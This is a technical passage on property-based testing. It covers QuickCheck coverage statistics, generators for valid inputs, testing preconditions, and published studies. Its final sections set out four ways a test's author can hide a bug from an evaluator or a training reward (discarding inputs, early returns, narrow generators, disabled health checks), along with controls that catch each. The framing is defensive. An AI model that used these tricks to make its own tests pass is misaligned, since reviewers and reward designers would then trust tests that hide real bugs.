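QuickCheck's `classify` reports how many test cases belong to a class, and `cover` adds a minimum percentage. For example, this version of the insertion test requires at least half of the valid lists to have more than one element:

```haskell
prop_Insert x xs =
  ordered xs ==>
  cover 50 (length xs >= 2) "non-trivial" $
  ordered (insert x xs)
```

QuickCheck's documentation includes a test of a sorting function that requires a minimum share of the lists to be long enough. Discarded lists do not count towards this share. In the sample run, only 26% of the valid lists were long enough, so QuickCheck printed a warning, but the property still passed.

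A shortfall can be bad luck, so `cover` only warns. If each input has exactly a 20% chance of belonging to a class and the requirement is 20%, a run of 100 inputs will fall short 46% of the time. Wrapping the property in `checkCoverage` makes a shortfall a failure, and QuickCheck then keeps generating inputs until it has strong evidence of whether the requirement is met.

Let n be the number of valid cases so far, k the number in the class and p the required share. The source code of QuickCheck calculates a Wilson confidence interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion. The rule works out as follows:

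fail if k/n < p − z√(p(1 − p)/n)

pass if k/n ≥ q + z√(q(1 − q)/n), where q = 0.9p

The `certainty` setting determines z. Its default of 10⁹ allows a one in a billion chance of error at each check and makes z about 6.11. The factor 0.9 is the default `tolerance`. Without it, a generator that met the requirement exactly might never produce enough evidence to pass. The check can either pass or fail when the true share is between 0.9p and p.

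QuickCheck applies the rule after 100 valid cases, then after 200, 400, 800 and so on. It also applies it when the run reaches its target, if the target is a different number. For a required share of 50%, the rule gives these limits:

| Valid cases | Fails with at most | Passes with at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 in the class | 76 in the class |
| 200 | 56 | 133 |
| 400 | 138 | 241 |
| 800 | 313 | 446 |
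| 1,600 | 677 | 842 |
| 3,200 | 1,427 | 1,612 |

The sample run had 26 non-trivial lists out of 100, so `checkCoverage` would have continued testing. If the share stayed the same, 200 valid cases would include 52 non-trivial lists, and the property would fail with the message "Insufficient coverage". A generator that met the 50% requirement exactly would usually pass after 3,200 or 6,400 cases.

The discard limit still applies, although it grows with the number of valid cases once a run passes its target. By the estimate in the section on discard limits, a sorted-list test whose lists can grow to 99 elements gives up after about 75 valid cases, before the first coverage check.

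Coverage checks take many more cases when the required class is rare. Suppose a QuickCheck version of the `paginate` test requires that 1% of valid cases be multiples of 50, the inputs that expose the bug. If a precondition discards them all, k stays at zero, and the rule needs about 3,700 valid cases to conclude that coverage is too low. The next check is at 6,400, so the test fails there. Setting `certainty` to 10⁶ makes it fail at 3,200. A sound test, in which 2% of inputs are multiples of 50, also takes 3,200 or 6,400 cases to pass. If the requirement were 2% instead of 1%, the sound test would typically need 204,800 cases, so it is better to require a lower percentage than the generator should produce.

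A related function, `coverTable`, sets requirements for the parts of an input. In the documentation's chatroom example, logging in, logging out and sending a message must each make up 25% of commands. QuickCheck warned that only 18% were logouts. In the same run, 56% of the command sequences were empty. The requirements apply to percentages of commands, not sequences, so a run could meet all three with just as many empty sequences.

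### Hedgehog and Hypothesis

Hedgehog's source code on Hackage also has a `cover` function that takes a minimum percentage. A shortfall fails the property, and by default the library compares the observed percentage directly with the minimum. A sound `paginate` test with a 2% requirement would therefore fail in the 40% of 100-case runs that generate fewer than two multiples of 50. With a 1% requirement, it would fail in 13% of runs.

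Hypothesis reports shares of test cases through `event()` but has no built-in way to require a minimum share. A script outside the test can add that requirement using Hypothesis' observability data. According to Hypothesis' *Observability tools*, setting an environment variable makes Hypothesis write a file with one row per test case, including the arguments, the lines of code that ran, and whether the case passed. The script can then count the passing rows in which n is a multiple of 50.

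Such a script doesn't need a sequential test if it only checks whether the class ever comes up. If 2% of inputs belong to the class, a run of 500 valid cases has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of missing it. The code coverage column may also help detect early returns. Hypothesis records an early return as a pass, but the line with the assertion would be missing from that row.

### Generators that build valid inputs

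A coverage requirement can fail a test that has too few interesting inputs, but someone still has to produce better ones. For sorted lists this is easy, since a generator can draw any list and sort it. For binary search trees, a generator can keep track of the range in which each key may lie:

```python
@composite
def search_trees(draw, low=0, high=100):
    if low > high or draw(booleans()):
        return None
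    key = draw(integers(low, high))
    left = draw(search_trees(low, key - 1))
    right = draw(search_trees(key + 1, high))
    return (left, key, right)
```

Every tree from this generator is valid, so the test needs no precondition and discards nothing. But the acceptance rate doesn't show which trees the generator produces or how often. If the coin flips are fair, half of the trees are empty and about an eighth have a single key. The generator also never produces a tree with a negative key or a key above 100.

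Another method is to insert random keys into an empty tree. This uses the program's own insertion function, so a fault in that function can affect the inputs. If insertion silently lost keys, for example, the test would run only on small trees.

Keles and colleagues measured how much such generators help. In Etna, a task is a mutant together with a property that it violates. A strategy solves the task if it finds a counterexample within 60 seconds in all ten trials. In Haskell, they compared hand-written generators with a simple strategy that builds random values of the right type and filters out the invalid ones. The programs were two kinds of search tree and two small programming languages.

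The hand-written generators solved every task, while the simple QuickCheck strategy solved 124 and failed on 43. On the 124 tasks that both solved, the hand-written generators were significantly faster on 83 and needed significantly fewer valid inputs on 89. Time lost to discards doesn't affect the count of valid inputs, so the hand-written generators also produced better valid inputs.

In Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs, they also tried generators that a tool derives automatically from the precondition, and fuzzers that use code coverage to guide the search. The results for red-black trees were:

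| Strategy | Tasks not solved |
|---|---|
| Random values of the right type, filtered | 23 |
| Fuzzer | 25 |
| Generator derived from the precondition | 10 |
| Hand-written generator | 0 |

The derived generators need a precondition written in a particular logical form. The hardest program, a version of the secure machine that Hriţcu and colleagues tested, had no precondition in that form, and filtering produced almost no valid inputs for it. The fuzzers solved about 30 tasks in at least one of the ten trials but fewer than ten tasks in all ten, so a single passing run of a fuzzer is weak evidence that the code is correct.

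Larger valid inputs can make a fault harder to find. One mutant deletes a key only if it is at the root of the tree, and the property exposes this only for certain pairs of keys. As the trees grew from three to 30 nodes, the generator needed more and more inputs to produce such a pair. For three tasks in one of the small languages, a hand-written generator sometimes needed fewer than 100 inputs to find the fault and sometimes more than 10,000. A default run of 100 cases could easily miss those faults.

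Experts wrote the generators behind the Etna results, each for a known precondition. Keles and colleagues point out that good generators can be extremely difficult to write, and that some have been research results in their own right. An agent's first attempt at a generator may well be worse than the experts' versions.

### Testing the precondition itself

A precondition is a small program that answers yes or no, so it can have bugs and a programmer can test it like any other program. This requires an independent definition of validity, written from the specification without looking at the test. For `paginate`, the specification accepts any number of records from 1 up:

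```python
for n in range(-100, 10_001):
    assert precondition(n) == (n >= 1)
```

With the precondition `n >= 1 and n % 50 != 0`, the loop fails at n = 50, even if nobody suspected that multiples of 50 were special. The loop doesn't call `paginate`, so it is fast enough to try every number in the range instead of a sample.

The comparison finds preconditions that are too loose as well as ones that are too strict. Random inputs can expose both faults for `paginate`. For search trees, though, nearly all large random trees are invalid, so they would hardly ever expose a precondition that is too strict. Finding that fault requires a generator of valid trees, all of which the precondition should accept. To find a precondition that is too loose, a tester can swap two keys in a valid tree to make it invalid.

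If the restriction is in the generator, there is no precondition to call. A tester could instead use Hypothesis's `find` function to search the generator's output for a value that meets a condition, such as being a multiple of 50. A successful search proves that the generator can produce such a value, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that it can't, since the value may just be rare.

Nelson, Rivera and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem while testing 642 predicates written by students at Brown University. Each predicate decides whether an output is correct for a given input, so in a property-based test it would be the check, not the precondition. But the method works for any yes-or-no function.

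The students wrote predicates for three tasks: sorting people by age, matching job candidates with companies, and topological sorting, which means listing items so that each comes after those it depends on. The researchers divided correctness in each task into six smaller properties, such as "the output leaves nothing out". They looked for examples of every combination of satisfied and violated properties, 64 per task. Many combinations are contradictory, which left 22, 44 and 37 combinations for the three tasks.

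For each remaining combination, they used Hypothesis to generate ten input-output pairs. They stopped searching after 20,000 unsuccessful candidates, which took about 40 minutes. They also used a solver, which can prove that no example exists up to a given size. A good predicate should accept the ten correct pairs and reject all the others. The table compares the Hypothesis pairs with test suites that the course staff had improved over several years.

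| Task | Student predicates | Faulty according to staff tests | Faulty according to Hypothesis pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 205 | 82 | 86 |
| Matching | 200 | 101 | 125 |
| Topological sorting | 237 | 135 | 159 |

At least 58% of the predicates were therefore faulty. After removing the most badly broken predicates, Nelson and colleagues used the Hypothesis pairs to compare the two kinds of mistake. They found 281 cases of a predicate accepting a wrong output and 73 of one rejecting a correct output. The second number is probably too low, because there were only ten correct pairs per task and they had already removed predicates that failed some other correct pairs.

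A check hides bugs when it accepts too much, whereas a precondition hides them when it rejects too much. The study therefore doesn't show how often preconditions hide bugs, and its subjects were students, most of them new to the method. It does show that people often make both mistakes when writing such functions, and that tests can find the mistakes without running the program the functions are meant to check.

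The independent tests also had gaps. The staff suite for topological sorting had no example in which the only unwanted items were repeats, so it could not catch a predicate that ignored repeats. The Hypothesis generator named items only with whole numbers, whereas the staff used arbitrary text, so the generated tests missed two faulty predicates.

### What an evaluator can control

If a test's author also chooses its settings, generator and coverage classes, the author can weaken all three together. The next table shows what happens if one of them is instead controlled by the evaluator, which is whoever decides whether to trust the test, such as a reviewer or the designer of a training reward. The table covers four ways of hiding the `paginate` bug, which affects 2% of inputs. "Caught" means that the control either rejects the test or exposes the bug in most or all runs.

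| Controlled by the evaluator | `assume(n % 50 != 0)` | Early return for multiples of 50 | Generator that skips them | `assume(n < 50)`, health check off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library settings | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Generator | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| Coverage class: 1% multiples of 50 | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| At least 100 valid cases | missed | missed | missed | caught |
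| The test must accept n = 50 | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| The check must reject a wrong result for n = 50 | caught | caught | missed | caught |

Fixing the library's discard limit and forbidding suppressed health checks catches only preconditions that reject nearly every input. The evaluator also has to make sure these settings take effect, because a test can override them. In Hypothesis, a test's own `@settings` line overrides the project's profile for every setting it names. In QuickCheck, options attached to a property override those passed to the runner. An evaluator can search for such overrides and reject tests that contain them, or wrap the QuickCheck property in the required options.

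If the evaluator supplies the generator, the test's author can't avoid inputs by never generating them, but can still discard them or return early. The evaluator's generator may also omit inputs, as the one with whole-number names did.

**Coverage classes** catch both discards and narrow generators if the evaluator thought of the right class. They miss early returns, because the library counts a test that returns early as a valid member of the class. If the author's property defines a class with the same label as the evaluator's, QuickCheck uses the author's definition to determine which inputs belong to it, so the evaluator should choose a label that the author can't guess.

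**A minimum number of valid cases** catches runs that pass after only one or two, such as those that Hypothesis cuts short. QuickCheck returns the numbers of valid and discarded cases in a result record that a script can check, but Keles and colleagues found that Rust's version of QuickCheck and Racket's RackCheck do not report discards. A minimum can't detect the problem with the `paginate` precondition, which discards too few inputs to bring the count below the minimum. It also can't distinguish 100 different inputs from 100 copies of the number 13.

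**Inputs that the test must accept.** The evaluator lists some valid inputs, here including 50, and runs the test on each. Any discard counts as a failure. Adding the inputs with `@example` is not enough, because Hypothesis silently skips those that fail an assumption. This control catches the `paginate` precondition every time, without thousands of test cases. But it protects only the listed inputs, and an author who can see the list can write a precondition that accepts only those. It also does not detect an early return, because the test appears to accept the input.

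The last row of the table closes that gap. The evaluator gives the check a listed input with a wrong output, such as 50 records and no pages, and requires the check to reject it. A test that returns early on multiples of 50 accepts the wrong output, which exposes the early return. SpecRL uses wrong outputs in a similar way to score specifications. The requirement works best if the author supplies the precondition and the check as separate functions and the evaluator runs the program. Combined with the evaluator's own generator, it catches all four ways of hiding the bug, but only for the inputs on the list.

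### Whether the evaluator must already know the valid inputs

All of these controls except the settings and the minimum count require someone who knows which inputs are valid, but that person could have written the test. If nobody knows, the evaluator's definition may be as wrong as the test author's.

For many programs, the evaluator needs only modest knowledge. The evaluator of `paginate` has to know that any positive number of records is valid, which is much less than knowing where the bug is. Listing required inputs takes even less knowledge, because a few examples from the specification, existing unit tests or real use are enough. The evaluator can also reuse the work. For example, the same definition of a valid search tree can be used for every property of insertion, deletion and lookup, and for every agent that writes tests for them.

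An imperfect definition can still be useful if it is independent. When it disagrees with the author's precondition about an input, at least one of them is wrong or the specification is unclear, and someone can inspect that input. Nelson and colleagues repeatedly compared the results from Hypothesis with those from the solver and found mistakes in their use of both. But two definitions that share a mistake will agree, which is a danger if the evaluator is another copy of the model that wrote the test, working from the same ambiguous sentence.

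The objection is strongest for inputs such as database queries and C programs. A complete definition of a valid C program is a large part of a compiler, and the compiler may be the program under test. An evaluator can still require the test to accept a few hundred programs known to be valid. That would expose a precondition that excludes a whole language feature, but probably not one that excludes a rare combination of features.
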